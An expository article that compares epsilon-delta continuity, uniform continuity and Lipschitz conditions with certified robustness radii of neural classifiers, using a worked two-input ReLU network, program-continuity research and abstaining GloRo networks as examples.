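# Epsilon-delta continuity and certified local robustness of neural classifiers

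## Limits, continuity and certified radii: the definitions

A function is continuous if small changes in its input produce only small changes in its output. Mathematicians make "small" exact with two positive numbers, ε (epsilon) for the distance the output may move and δ (delta) for the distance the input may move. A function is continuous at a point if, for every ε, however small, there is some δ such that moving the input less than δ from that point moves the output less than ε.

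Robustness certificates in machine learning prove a similar statement. A neural classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the colour values of an image, and returns a label, such as "stop sign". A robustness certificate is a proof that the label stays the same at every input within a stated distance of a given one. Researchers want such proofs because many trained networks change their label after changes to the input that are too small for a person to notice.

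The two ideas also share some history. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks that have certificates by design, bases its guarantee on "a nineteenth-century inequality", the Lipschitz condition, which is a strong form of continuity. How similar the two ideas are depends on the exact wording of their definitions.

### Limits and continuity at a point

Let f be a function of one real variable and c a point on the line. The number b is the limit of f at c if the following holds:

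> For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that every x with 0 < |x − c| < δ satisfies |f(x) − b| < ε.

The "0 <" leaves out the point c itself. The value f(c) therefore has no bearing on the limit, and f need not even have a value there. Continuity at c brings the point back in and makes f(c) the target:

> For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that every x with |x − c| < δ satisfies |f(x) − f(c)| < ε.

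Math Tutor's *Alternative definition of continuity*, a page from an online calculus course, states that f is continuous at c exactly when f has a limit at c and that limit equals f(c). For example, suppose the value of x² at 3 is changed from 9 to 0. The limit at 3 is still 9, because the values at nearby points have not changed. The altered function is not continuous at 3, because this limit no longer equals its value there.

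The order of the quantifiers "for every" and "there is" matters a great deal, and teachers often explain it as a game. A challenger names a tolerance ε, and the defender, who maintains that f is continuous at c, answers with a δ. *Constructive mathematics and teaching* (2023) describes the same game for limits of sequences and includes the last move, in which the challenger picks any point that the answer allows and the players check who has won. The defender needs a strategy, meaning a rule that gives a winning δ for every possible ε. Kovács (2017), in *The epsilon-delta game and the chess*, compares the limit to a "mate in two" chess problem, where White needs a first move that still allows mate whatever Black replies. *Constructive mathematics and teaching* also repeats a remark by the educator Konstantinov that quite a few mathematics students at Moscow State University could not win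 the game for the square root function, even after passing the calculus exam.

The function x² at the point 3 gives a full game. The defender has to control |x² − 9|, which factors:

|x² − 9| = |x + 3| · |x − 3|

The second factor is the distance that δ limits directly. The first one varies with x, so the defender decides never to answer with a δ above 1. Then x lies between 2 and 4, x + 3 is below 7, and |x² − 9| is at most 7 · |x − 3|. That product is below ε whenever |x − 3| is below ε/7. The strategy is therefore

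δ = min(1, ε/7).

*The Definition of the Limit*, a worked calculus exercise from Paul's Online Notes, uses the same steps at the point 2, with 5 in place of 7.

If the challenger names ε = 1, the defender answers δ = 1/7, about 0.143. For ε = 0.1 the answer is 1/70. The largest δ that wins is √(9 + ε) − 3, about 0.162 at ε = 1, but the defender doesn't need it, since every smaller positive δ wins too. A slightly larger δ loses. Kovács offers δ = 3 − √(9 − ε), which is about 0.172 at ε = 1. That is the largest distance that works to the left of 3, where the curve is less steep, but on the right the challenger can pick x = 3.17, whose square, 10.0489, is more than 1 away from 9. This one point is enough to defeat Kovács's δ, because the condition covers every x within δ of 3.

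A function with a jump shows that the defender can answer some values of ε and still lose the game. Let g(x) be 0 for x < 3 and 1 for x ≥ 3. At x = 3, any δ works if the challenger names ε = 2. No δ works for ε = 1/2, because every interval around 3 contains points to the left of 3, where g is 0 and therefore differs from g(3) by 1.

Bernard Bolzano came close to the modern definition of continuity in 1817, when he required the change in a function's value to become smaller than any given quantity if the change in x is small enough. Bair, Błaszczyk and colleagues (2020), in *Continuity between Cauchy and Bolzano*, call this an incipient ε–δ definition and contrast it with Augustin-Louis Cauchy's 1821 definitions, which use infinitely small increments. Grabiner (1983), in *Who Gave You the Epsilon?*, nevertheless attributes the first ε–δ proofs to Cauchy, who used both letters in 1823 for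 an inequality about derivatives. Sinkevich (2015), in *On the history of epsilontics*, replies that Cauchy never made δ a function of ε, and credits the full method to Karl Weierstrass, based on lecture notes that H. A. Schwarz took as a student in Berlin in 1861.

### One δ for every point

When a function is continuous at every point of its domain, the δ that works for a given ε may differ from point to point. For x² with ε = 1, the largest δ that works is about 0.162 at the point 3, about 0.0167 at 30 and about 0.00167 at 300. This δ shrinks toward 0 as the point grows, so no single positive δ works on the whole real line.

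Uniform continuity is the stronger property in which one does:

> For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that all x and y in the domain with |x − y| < δ satisfy |f(x) − f(y)| < ε.

Uniform continuity requires that, for each ε, a single δ work at every point in the domain. The function x² is uniformly continuous on a bounded interval such as 0 to 10, but not on the whole real line. Grabiner observes that Cauchy's definition does not distinguish pointwise from uniform continuity, and Sinkevich credits Eduard Heine with stating uniform continuity in ε–δ terms in 1872.

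The Lipschitz condition goes further and fixes how δ depends on ε. A function satisfies it with the Lipschitz constant L if

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · |x − y| for all x and y in the domain.

If a function has Lipschitz constant L, its output moves at most L times as far as its input, so δ = ε/L satisfies the definition of continuity for every ε > 0 at every point. On the interval from 0 to 10, the function x² has L = 20, because |x² − y²| = |x + y| · |x − y| and x + y is never more than 20.

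Uniform continuity does not imply the Lipschitz condition. The square root function on the numbers from 0 upwards is uniformly continuous, since δ = ε² works at every point, but near 0 it rises too steeply for any Lipschitz constant L. Moving from 0 to 0.0001 changes the output by 0.01, a hundred times the change in the input, and this ratio grows without bound as the step from 0 shrinks. A modulus of continuity is a function that bounds the output change for each size t of the input change, and it can describe both Lipschitz functions and uniformly continuous functions that are not Lipschitz. For example, 20t is a modulus of continuity for x² on the interval from 0 to 10, and √t is one for the square root.

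According to Brau and colleagues, Rudolf Lipschitz first wrote such an inequality in 1864, in a study of Fourier series, with a power of |x − y| on the right-hand side. The condition now named after him is the case where the power is 1. The square root function satisfies the inequality with power 1/2.

### Classifiers, perturbations and radii

All of these definitions carry over to inputs with many coordinates once there is a way to measure distance between them. An input is then a list x = (x1, …, xd), where d is the input dimension. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three numbers per pixel, so d is 3,072. Write h for a perturbation, the list of changes that turns x into x + h. Two measures of its size are standard:

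- The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the summed squares of the changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, ignoring its sign.

The perturbation (0.6, −0.8) has ℓ2 norm 1 and ℓ∞ norm 0.8. The ℓ∞ norm is never larger than the ℓ2 norm. In the plane, the points within ℓ2 distance 1 of a centre fill a disc, and the points within ℓ∞ distance 1 fill the square around that disc. Both sets are called balls. An open ball leaves out the points at exactly the stated distance, and a closed ball includes them.

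A neural classifier works in two steps. First, the network computes a score function, which gives each class a real number. Then the label function picks the class with the largest score, using a fixed rule for ties. The margin is the gap between the largest score and the second largest. The score function is continuous for the usual networks, but the label function jumps at the inputs where the label changes, which form the decision boundary.

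An adversarial perturbation is a small h that changes the label, usually from right to wrong. Brau and colleagues credit the discovery to two groups. Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade support vector machines (an older kind of classifier) and neural networks at test time. Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". Such perturbations take little computation to find, but random noise rarely produces one unless the noise is large. Testing a network on randomly disturbed inputs therefore gives poor evidence about the worst case, and an attack may fail only because it was weak.

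The exact measure of the worst case at an input x is its robustness radius, the distance from x to the nearest input with a different label. For most networks nobody can read this distance off directly. A certified radius r is a proven lower bound on it:

> Every perturbation h with ‖h‖ < r leaves the label at x + h equal to the label at x.

The double bars stand for whichever norm is in use, and a certificate must name it. If a radius is valid, so is every smaller one, just as every smaller δ also satisfies the definition of continuity. The robustness radius is the largest value of r that can be proved. Some methods obtain r from a bound on how fast the scores can change, and others from a computation that covers a whole region of inputs at once.

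A classifier's robustness is separate from our ability to prove it. Brau and colleagues point to networks that may be hard to fool but whose robustness we have no means of showing. By contrast, a linear classifier has an exact formula for the distance from an input to its boundary, but that distance can be tiny. Instead of computing a radius, a user can fix one in advance and check whether the prediction stays the same within it. A method for checking this is sound if it never certifies a false statement, and complete if it settles every case. A sound but incomplete method must sometimes return "unknown".

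Researchers compare classifiers by their certified accuracy at a chosen radius, which is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which the certified radius is at least that large.

In calculus, ε is a tolerance on the output and δ bounds the change in the input. Most machine-learning papers instead write ε for the size of the input change, which can mislead readers who know the calculus definition. Brau and colleagues, for example, call a classifier "ε-robust" at x if the label is constant within distance ε of x, and they use δ for the perturbation itself. The calculus usage is older, and Grabiner traces its ε to the French *erreur*, the error of an approximation, which is a quantity on the output side. From here on, ε always means an output tolerance, whatever notation the original paper uses.

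| Quantity | Calculus textbooks | Brau and colleagues | From here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed change of the output | ε | no symbol, since the label may not change | ε |
| Allowed change of the input | δ | ε | δ for continuity, r for a certificate |
| The change of the input itself | x − c | δ | h |

### A classifier with two inputs

A network small enough to check by hand makes these terms concrete. It uses the function ReLU (rectified linear unit), the most common building block of neural networks, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by 0. Its score is

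s(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2),

and the label is A if s(x) is above 0 and B otherwise. The same network fits the two-step description above: ReLU(x1 + x2) is the score for class A, ReLU(x1 − x2) is the score for class B, the larger one wins, and ties go to B. At the input (1, 1) the scores are 2 and 0. The label is A and the margin is 2.

Each ReLU is either active or 0, so the plane divides into four regions with a simple formula in each.

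| Region | Score s | Label |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 − x2 > 0 | 2 · x2 | A if x2 > 0, otherwise B |
| x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | A |
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 > 0 | x2 − x1, which is negative | B |
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 0 | B |

Every point in the second region has x2 > 0, because x2 ≥ x1 and x1 + x2 > 0 there. The first two rows therefore combine into one rule: the label is A exactly when x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 > 0. The points labeled A form a wedge with its corner at the origin, and the edges of the wedge are the decision boundary. One edge runs right along the horizontal axis through (1, 0), and the other runs up and to the left through (−1, 1).

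Solving s(x) = 0 would have included points that are not on the boundary, because the score here is also 0 throughout the fourth region. At a point such as (−1, 0), all the neighbours have label B, so no boundary runs through it. Brau and colleagues describe the boundary of a two-class model as the set where the score is 0, which works for most scores but not for this one.

The robustness radius at (1, 1) is exactly 1 in both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. If each coordinate changes by less than 1, both stay above 0, so x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 > 0, and the label is still A. This covers every perturbation with ℓ∞ norm below 1, and also every one with ℓ2 norm below 1, because the ℓ∞ norm is never larger than the ℓ2 norm. The radius is therefore at least 1 in both norms. It is also at most 1, because the point (1, 0) is at distance 1 from (1, 1) in both norms and has score ReLU(1) − ReLU(1) = 0, which gives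 it label B.

The distance from (1, 1) to the boundary is 1 in both norms, but the nearest boundary points differ. In ℓ2, the disc around (1, 1) touches the boundary only at (1, 0), since the other edge of the wedge is √2 away. In ℓ∞, the whole bottom side of the square, from (0, 0) to (2, 0), lies on the boundary, and all of it has label B.

The point (1, 0) also shows why the definition of a certified radius uses a strict inequality. The open ball of radius 1 around (1, 1) has label A throughout, but the closed ball includes (1, 0), which has label B. Brau and colleagues define robustness with a closed ball, so under their definition the classifier is robust at (1, 1) for every radius below 1 but not for 1 itself, and there is no largest valid radius. At (1, −1), the label is B and the robustness radius is again 1, but the closed ball of radius 1 also has label B throughout because ties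 go to B. With open balls, the tie rule does not affect the radius.

A toy test set illustrates certified accuracy. It contains (1, 1) and (2, 0.3), both with true class A, and (1, −1), with true class B. The classifier labels all three correctly, and their robustness radii are 1, 0.3 and 1 in either norm. At radius 0.5, no sound method can give a certified accuracy above two thirds, because (2, 0.3) has a differently labelled neighbour within that distance. If the true class of (1, −1) were A, the maximum would fall to one third, although the predicted label there would be just as stable.

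## What a certificate at one input guarantees

Let F be the label function of a classifier and x one of its inputs. Here are continuity of F at x and a certificate for F at x, one under the other:

For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ < δ has a label less than ε away from F(x).

> Every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ < r has the label F(x).

The certificate has a specific number r where the definition of continuity has "there is a δ". It has no "for every ε", so the only quantifier the two share is "every x′".

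### Quantifier by quantifier

The ε–δ definition of continuity requires a distance between labels. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) uses the discrete metric, which puts equal labels at distance 0 and different labels at distance 1. If ε = 0.3, the only label less than ε away from F(x) is F(x) itself, so δ must be the radius of a ball around x in which every input has the label F(x). The same ball works for every positive ε up to and including 1, because the distance must be strictly less than ε. If ε is above 1, every label is close enough and any δ works.

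So every ε up to 1 makes the same demand, and larger ones make none. "For every ε" collapses, and continuity at x becomes:

> There is a δ > 0 such that every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ < δ has the label F(x).

Continuity at x means that all points in some ball around x have the same label. This is true even if the distance between different labels isn't always 1. For example, "truck" could be closer to "car" than to "stop sign". A finite list of labels still has a smallest distance between two different labels, and every positive ε up to that distance gives the same condition.

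The remaining difference is that continuity requires only that a suitable δ exists, even if nobody can name it, while a certificate must state a radius r and include a proof that it works. F is continuous at x exactly when its robustness radius there is positive, and a certificate proves that this radius is at least r. At a boundary point such as (1, 0) in the two-input network above, the radius is 0, so F is not continuous there.

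Epsilon-delta continuity at a point and certified local robustness are both statements about a single input x. A certificate at x gives no information about inputs outside its ball. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that there is no principled guidance on which inputs to check, so people usually pick them ad hoc.

### From a certificate to continuity and back

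A certificate with r > 0 implies that F is continuous at x, because the defender can answer every ε with δ = r. It also implies continuity at every other point y of the open ball. Let

δ = r − ‖y − x‖,

which is positive because y is inside the ball. If ‖z − y‖ < δ, then the triangle inequality gives

‖z − x‖ ≤ ‖z − y‖ + ‖y − x‖ < r,

so z has the label F(x), which is also the label of y. This argument hands y a certified radius of r − ‖y − x‖ without any new computation. For instance, the radius of 1 at (1, 1) in the two-input network gives (1, 0.4) a radius of 0.4, which happens to be exact. It gives (1.3, 1) a radius of 0.7, although the robustness radius there is again 1.

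Continuity of the scores usually guarantees some positive radius. *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) proves this for any input x at which one class, A, has strictly the largest score. For each other class i, let gᵢ be the score of A minus the score of i. Each gᵢ is continuous and gᵢ(x) is positive, so applying the definition of continuity at x with ε = gᵢ(x) gives a δᵢ > 0 such that gᵢ changes by less than gᵢ(x) within distance δᵢ of x, and therefore stays positive. There are finitely many classes, so the smallest δᵢ is also positive, and within that distance of x, A still has the largest score.

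The label function is continuous at x if one class scores strictly higher than all the others there, but it can also be continuous at a tie, as it is at (−1, 0) in the two-input network.

The proof gives no value for the radius, because the definition of continuity guarantees only that each δᵢ exists and is positive. Continuity of F at x also implies no general positive lower bound on the radius. For example, the two-input network has robustness radius exactly t at the input (1, t), for t between 0 and 1. Its scores are continuous and its label function is continuous at every such input, but the radius can be arbitrarily small because t can be.

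Continuity at x does not guarantee the label at any particular perturbed input. Suppose F is continuous at x and someone changes the label at another input x′, at distance t from x. F is still continuous at x, because δ can be as small as needed and the ball of radius t/2 around x leaves out x′. The same is true if someone changes the labels at a million such points, since a small enough ball leaves them all out. An adversarial example at distance 0.001 therefore refutes a certificate with r = 0.01 but is no evidence against continuity. Refuting continuity would take a sequence of adversarial examples converging to x.

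Having a limit at x is a weaker condition than being continuous at x, because a limit ignores the label at x itself. For example, suppose a classifier F has one input x and computes the score ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|. F assigns label A if the score is above 0 and B otherwise, so only the input 0 has label B. The labels near 0 have the limit A, but F is not continuous at 0, and the label is not constant within any positive radius of 0.

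This network also helps in judging proposals to relax "every x′", the one quantifier that certificates and continuity share. Huang and colleagues allow the ball to contain adversarial examples as long as they fill less than a chosen fraction of its volume. This fraction is the ε in their title. They relax the requirement partly because full certificates are often unattainable. They cite a result for a well-trained image network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in which more than 90% of the regions of radius 2/255 contained an adversarial example. Mangal and colleagues similarly ask for a bound that holds with high probability over pairs of nearby inputs that the network is likely to receive. They argue that very unlikely failures may be acceptable when nobody is attacking the network.

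Volume is a sensible thing to measure because the result about strict winners also applies to adversarial examples. If the wrong class has strictly the largest score, the example lies in a ball of inputs with the same wrong label, and that ball has positive volume. This can fail when scores tie. In the |x| network, 0 is the only point with label B among those less than 2 away from the input 1. A single point has no length, so the region passes the relaxed test for any permitted fraction, even though the robustness radius at 1 is only 1. Random noise would practically never hit 0, but an attacker who can choose inputs exactly will choose it. The relaxed versions are therefore reasonable against noise, but a guarantee against an attacker must cover every point in the region.

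### Scores need more than one tolerance

Scores are real numbers and can change by arbitrarily small amounts, so each ε sets a different requirement for them. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines a property that covers one such requirement. A network has this property at x, for a given δ and ε, if every input within δ of x has all its scores within ε of their values at x. This corresponds to one round of the game, with a single ε and a single δ. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) defines the same property with the two letters swapped and calls it "standard robustness".

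Katz and colleagues tested five inputs to a network from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. They kept δ at 0.018 and varied the tolerance ε. All five inputs had the property at ε = 0.03, but one failed at ε = 0.02 and two failed at ε = 0.01. For the input that failed at both smaller tolerances, the proof at ε = 0.03 took more than ten hours on one machine, and it didn't guarantee the property at ε = 0.02. Despite these failures, the network's scores are continuous, because it consists of ReLUs and weighted sums, so a small enough δ would have given all five inputs the property at both smaller tolerances.

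For functions in general, finding a δ that works for one ε does not imply continuity. Let f(x) be 0 if x is rational and 0.1 if x is irrational. With ε = 0.2, every δ works at every point, because the values of f never differ by more than 0.1. With ε = 0.05, no δ works at any point, because every interval contains both rational and irrational numbers, so f is continuous nowhere.

A single pair of ε and δ limits how large a jump can be. If all the values in a ball are within ε of the value at its centre, any two of them differ by less than 2ε. Scores can still have smaller jumps, so one pair does little to establish that they are continuous. For labels, one pair is enough if ε is 1 or less. Any change of label is a distance of 1, so the label must be constant in the ball, and the same δ works for every other ε.

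Scores also differ from labels in that a guarantee at one input may not extend to the other points of the ball. Wurm gives the example of the function f that equals x when x is rational and 0 when x is irrational. It satisfies |f(x) − f(0)| ≤ |x| for every x, so it is continuous at 0 with δ = ε. It is discontinuous at every other point, and therefore not Lipschitz on any interval around 0. A label certificate at x, by contrast, guarantees local robustness at every interior point of its ball, because all labels in the ball equal F(x). Two scores within ε of the score at x can differ from each other by almost 2ε.

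None of these irregular functions is a realistic network. A network's scores would jump only if it had a discontinuous component, such as a step function, and Huang and colleagues note that the standard layers are Lipschitz, which is a stronger condition than continuity. The same is true of the networks that adversarial examples fool, so robust and fragile networks differ in the size of δ, not in whether their scores are continuous.

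The function sin(1000x) is continuous everywhere, but it can require a very small δ. At x = 0 with ε = 0.5, |sin(1000x)| must stay below 0.5 whenever |x| < δ, so δ can be at most about 0.00052. Suppose a classifier assigns label A when 0.5 + sin(1000x) is above 0 and label B otherwise. At the input 0 the score is 0.5, well above the threshold, but the robustness radius is again only about 0.00052. Replacing 1000 with 1,000,000 would make the radius a thousand times smaller, and the function would still be continuous everywhere.

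Certificates are formally closely related to these single rounds, and Wurm converts each into the other by adding layers to the network. To check whether any score moves by more than ε, the enlarged network computes the scores at x and x′ and outputs how far each score rose, how far each fell, and the constant ε. The constant is a largest output exactly when no score has moved by more than ε, which turns the question about scores into one about labels. For the reverse conversion, the added layers sum ReLU(score of i − score of j) over every class i other than j, the class that should have the highest score. The sum is 0 wherever no class scores higher than j, so the certificate becomes the claim that the sum stays at 0 throughout the ball.

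For labels, a finite radius can replace a limit. Inside the ball, it implies everything that continuity would, because labels can't change by a small amount. It also gives users a distance to compare with the perturbations they expect. For scores, one radius with one tolerance is not enough. The defender needs a rule, such as the Lipschitz condition, that gives a δ for every ε, with values of δ that are not too small for practical use.

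### Continuity as a specification for programs

Between 2010 and 2012, researchers in program verification moved from proving continuity to proving Lipschitz bounds for ordinary software. In *Continuity Analysis of Programs*, Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2010) wanted to check programs whose inputs contain small errors, such as embedded controllers that read slightly unreliable sensors. Their method tries to prove from a program's text that it computes a continuous function, and they showed that the method is sound with respect to the ε–δ definition.

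The main obstacle is branching, since a tiny change in the input can send a program down a different branch. Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012), in *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*, give this rule for a program of the form "if b then P else Q". It is continuous if P and Q are continuous and agree wherever an arbitrarily small change can flip the condition b. Their example is

if x > 2 then x/2 else −5x + 11.

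The condition can flip only at x = 2, where both branches give 1, so the program is continuous. The last step of a two-class classifier is also a branch, "if s > 0 then A else B". It fails the test because the two branches return different labels at s = 0.

Many programs full of branches are still continuous. If every number in a list changes by at most t, every entry of the sorted list changes by at most t, even though the numbers may swap places. Finding shortest paths in a network of N edges is more like classification. If each edge length changes by t, the shortest distances, like a classifier's scores, change by at most N · t, but the path itself, like a label, can switch abruptly to a different route. The researchers' implementation proved continuity for 11 of 13 such algorithms, and Quick Sort was one of the two it could not prove continuous.

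*Proving Programs Robust*, by Chaudhuri, Gulwani and colleagues, explains the move from continuity to Lipschitz bounds. Continuity is "too weak a robustness property for many settings" because it allows a small but finite change in the input to cause a disproportionately large change in the output. Their example is the function eˣ, which is continuous everywhere. At x = 20, an input error of 0.01 changes its output by about 4.9 million. Sensor errors have a definite size, and continuity alone doesn't limit how much an error of that size can change the output.

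The new specification allows the output to change by at most K times the change in the input. K may depend on the size of the input, such as the length of a list, but not on the values in it. A program that computes x² for arbitrary real x fails this specification.

Chaudhuri and colleagues show that a program on real numbers satisfies the bound K exactly when it is continuous and each path through its branches satisfies the bound separately. In the example above, the two branches have slopes 1/2 and −5 and meet at x = 2, so the whole program has the Lipschitz constant 5. Without checking that the branches meet, the slopes alone would not prove any Lipschitz bound, because the jump between two branches with small slopes can be arbitrarily large.

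The 2012 article gives another reason to want a quantitative property, which is that every program is trivially continuous in an integer input, since the only arbitrarily small change to an integer is no change. A Lipschitz bound still limits how much the output can change when an integer input changes. The program "if x > 0 then x + 1 else x" has the Lipschitz constant 2 on the integers, because a step from 0 to 1 moves the output from 0 to 2. On the real numbers, the same program jumps at 0 and has no Lipschitz constant.

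Continuity at an input guarantees that some δ exists but doesn't specify its size. A robustness certificate gives a definite perturbation size within which the classifier's label doesn't change, but only for the input it certifies. A Lipschitz bound on the label function would cover every input, but no such bound exists, because a classifier with more than one label is discontinuous somewhere.

### Stable predictions and correct predictions

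A certificate at x guarantees that the classifier's prediction stays the same throughout a ball around x, whether or not that prediction is correct. If a model is confidently wrong at x, as Brau and colleagues put it, the certificate guarantees only that it stays confidently wrong nearby. For example, a classifier that labels every image "stop sign" has a label function that is continuous everywhere, and every radius is valid at every input, but its accuracy on ten equally common classes is 10%.

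Adversarial examples can themselves have certificates. In the two-input network, the input (2, 0.3) has true class A and gets label A. An attacker who lowers the second coordinate by 0.5 produces (2, −0.2), which gets label B. The robustness radius at this point is 0.2, so a sound method may certify the wrong label there with any radius up to 0.2.

Such a certificate is still somewhat useful to a user who sees only the altered input. Distance is symmetric, so a certificate with radius r at the received input also covers the original if the attacker moved it by less than r. Here the attacker moved it by 0.5, too far for the certificate to cover the original. If the certified radius had been larger than any change the attacker could make, the user would have known that the attack had not altered the prediction, although the prediction might have been wrong on the original input.

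Correctness doesn't imply stability either. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that a program can return the right output for each input even though a little noise can change that output radically. They conclude that robustness is needed in addition to proofs of correctness.

Huang and colleagues infer from their result on strict winners that a correctly classified point has a neighbourhood in which every point is correctly classified, but their proof shows only that every point there gets the same label. For all of those labels to be correct, the true class must also stay the same around x. Katz and colleagues expect a large radius deep inside the region of one class but would accept a tiny one near the border with another, where the true class soon changes. This is one of their reasons for preferring a tolerance on the scores, which still makes sense near such borders.

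Certified accuracy combines stability, which is proved for each input, with correctness, which is checked against labels that people gave the test set. New inputs have no such labels once the classifier is in use. According to Brau and colleagues, certifying correctness would require the model to have access to the true class at that moment, and no current approach comes close. A user can therefore have a proof that the prediction for a new input is stable, but only the accuracy on past data as a reason to think it is right.

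## From one input to every input: decision boundaries and abstention

Uniform continuity requires one δ for every point of the domain. The corresponding requirement for a classifier is one radius for every input:

> There is an r > 0 such that any two inputs x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖ < r have the same label.

If the inputs fill a box, such as all images with pixel values between 0 and 1, only a classifier that gives every input the same label can keep its label constant within distance r of every input. The straight line between any two inputs stays in the box and can be divided into steps shorter than r. No step changes the label, so the two inputs have the same label. With r = 0.01 in the ℓ∞ norm, 101 equal steps are enough to get from any image to any other.

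### Why some input always has radius 0

Letting the radius vary from input to input, as δ does in ordinary continuity, doesn't help. Zhou and colleagues prove that a classifier on a box is continuous everywhere only if it is constant. Suppose a classifier is continuous everywhere. Each input with label A then has a ball around it in which every input has label A. The set of inputs with label A is therefore open, meaning that it contains a ball around each of its points, and so is the set for every other label. A classifier that assigns two or more labels would divide the box into two or more non-empty open sets that don't overlap, which is impossible because a box is connected.

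The last step can be proved by contradiction for inputs on a line. Suppose the label function is continuous, 0 has label A and 1 has label B. Let c be the point where the unbroken stretch of label A starting at 0 ends. If c has label A, the inputs just after c also have label A by continuity, so the stretch doesn't end at c. If c has another label, the inputs just before c have that label too, but they are in the stretch and so have label A. Both cases are contradictions, so the label function must jump at some input, and the robustness radius there is 0.

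A network's scores, by contrast, are uniformly continuous on the box, so for each ε a single δ works at every input. This follows from the Heine–Cantor theorem, which applies to every continuous function on a closed and bounded domain. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) defines global robustness as a finite version of this property, with a box of inputs and one fixed pair of tolerances. It calls the property relational because it compares the network's outputs at two inputs.

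Uniformly continuous scores don't give the labels a common radius, because the tolerance for score changes depends on the input. The label at x does not change as long as every score moves by less than half the margin, and the margin shrinks to 0 at the decision boundary. In the two-input network, the scores at (1, t) are 1 + t and 1 − t for t between 0 and 1, so the margin is 2t and the tolerance is t. No single δ works for every t, although a suitable δ exists for each one.

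### How fast the radius can change

Let R(x) be the robustness radius at x. It can't drop suddenly on the way to the boundary, since for any two inputs x and y

|R(x) − R(y)| ≤ ‖x − y‖.

The previous section showed that if x has radius r, any y within that radius has a radius of at least r − ‖x − y‖. Setting r = R(x) gives R(y) ≥ R(x) − ‖x − y‖. This also holds for every y farther away, because the right-hand side is then 0 or less. Exchanging x and y gives R(x) ≥ R(y) − ‖x − y‖, so |R(x) − R(y)| ≤ ‖x − y‖.

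The radius at y is therefore at most R(x) + ‖y − x‖. The two-input network reaches this limit in the ℓ2 norm, where moving up by 0.2 from (1, 1) raises the radius from 1 to 1.2.

So although the label function has no Lipschitz constant, the distance R(x) from an input x to the function's nearest jump has Lipschitz constant 1. For the ℓ2 norm, Brau and colleagues add that R changes at a rate of exactly 1 in its steepest direction at almost every input. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) uses R as a score, giving R(x) to the predicted class and 0 to every other class. The difference between any two scores then has Lipschitz constant 1, and a certificate based on that constant covers exactly the inputs that are robust. But R is hard to compute. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) notes that nobody can construct it for the most accurate possible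 classifier, because that classifier is unknown.

### Abstention

A classifier that could compute R(x) could simply refuse to answer wherever R(x) is too small. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, built networks that do this with a lower bound on R. They add an output ⊥, which means that the network abstains, and define a classifier as globally robust at distance r if

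> any two inputs at most r apart have the same label, or at least one of them gets ⊥.

The walking argument fails under this definition because the outputs along a walk can run A, A, ⊥, ⊥, B. Every pair of neighbours passes the test although the two ends disagree. The zone of ⊥ between A and B only has to be too wide to cross in one step of length r.

The function with the extra output is still discontinuous, because the connectedness theorem applies to ⊥ as it does to any other label. At the edge of the zone, an arbitrarily small change can turn an answer into an abstention. An attacker can exploit this to stop the classifier from answering, but can't use a change of size r or less to turn one answer into another.

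Leino and colleagues call their construction a GloRo network. Let yᵢ be the score of class i at the input x, let j be the class with the highest score, and let Kᵢ be a known Lipschitz constant for the score of class i. The score of ⊥ is

y⊥ = the largest value of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ) · r over all classes i other than j.

The network predicts j only if yⱼ is above y⊥. To prove that such a prediction is certified, take any x′ within r of x. The score of j at x′ is at least yⱼ − Kⱼ · r, and the score of any other class i is at most yᵢ + Kᵢ · r. Since yⱼ > yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ) · r, the first bound is larger than the second, so j still has the highest score at x′.

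A GloRo network built with radius r/2 is globally robust at distance r. Suppose it assigned different classes A and B to two inputs at most r apart. Their midpoint is within r/2 of both, so both certificates would apply to it, and the original network would have to label it both A and B, which is impossible.

The two-input network shows how serious this drawback can be. In the ℓ2 norm, both scores have Lipschitz constant √2, so with r = 0.25 the score of ⊥ is the lower score plus about 0.71.

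| Input | Top score | Score of ⊥ | Output | Robustness radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.71 | A | 1 |
| (2, 0.3) | 2.3 | 2.41 | ⊥ | 0.3 |
| (1, 0.1) | 1.1 | 1.61 | ⊥ | 0.1 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | 0.71 | ⊥ | 0.71 |

Only (1, 0.1) is actually within 0.25 of the boundary. Leino and colleagues also give a tighter version, which uses the Lipschitz constant of the difference between two scores. That constant is 2 here, so the score of ⊥ at (2, 0.3) falls to 2.2 and the network outputs A. At (−1, 0), both versions abstain for every positive r because both class scores are 0. The same happens at (−100, 0), even though the robustness radius there is about 71.

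A network that always abstains is also globally robust, so training has to discourage abstention. Leino and colleagues never use ⊥ as a training label, so every abstention on a training example counts as an error. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, their network gave correct and certified answers for 63% of the test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, several percentage points more than any earlier method. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) examines how rounding can invalidate such certificates.

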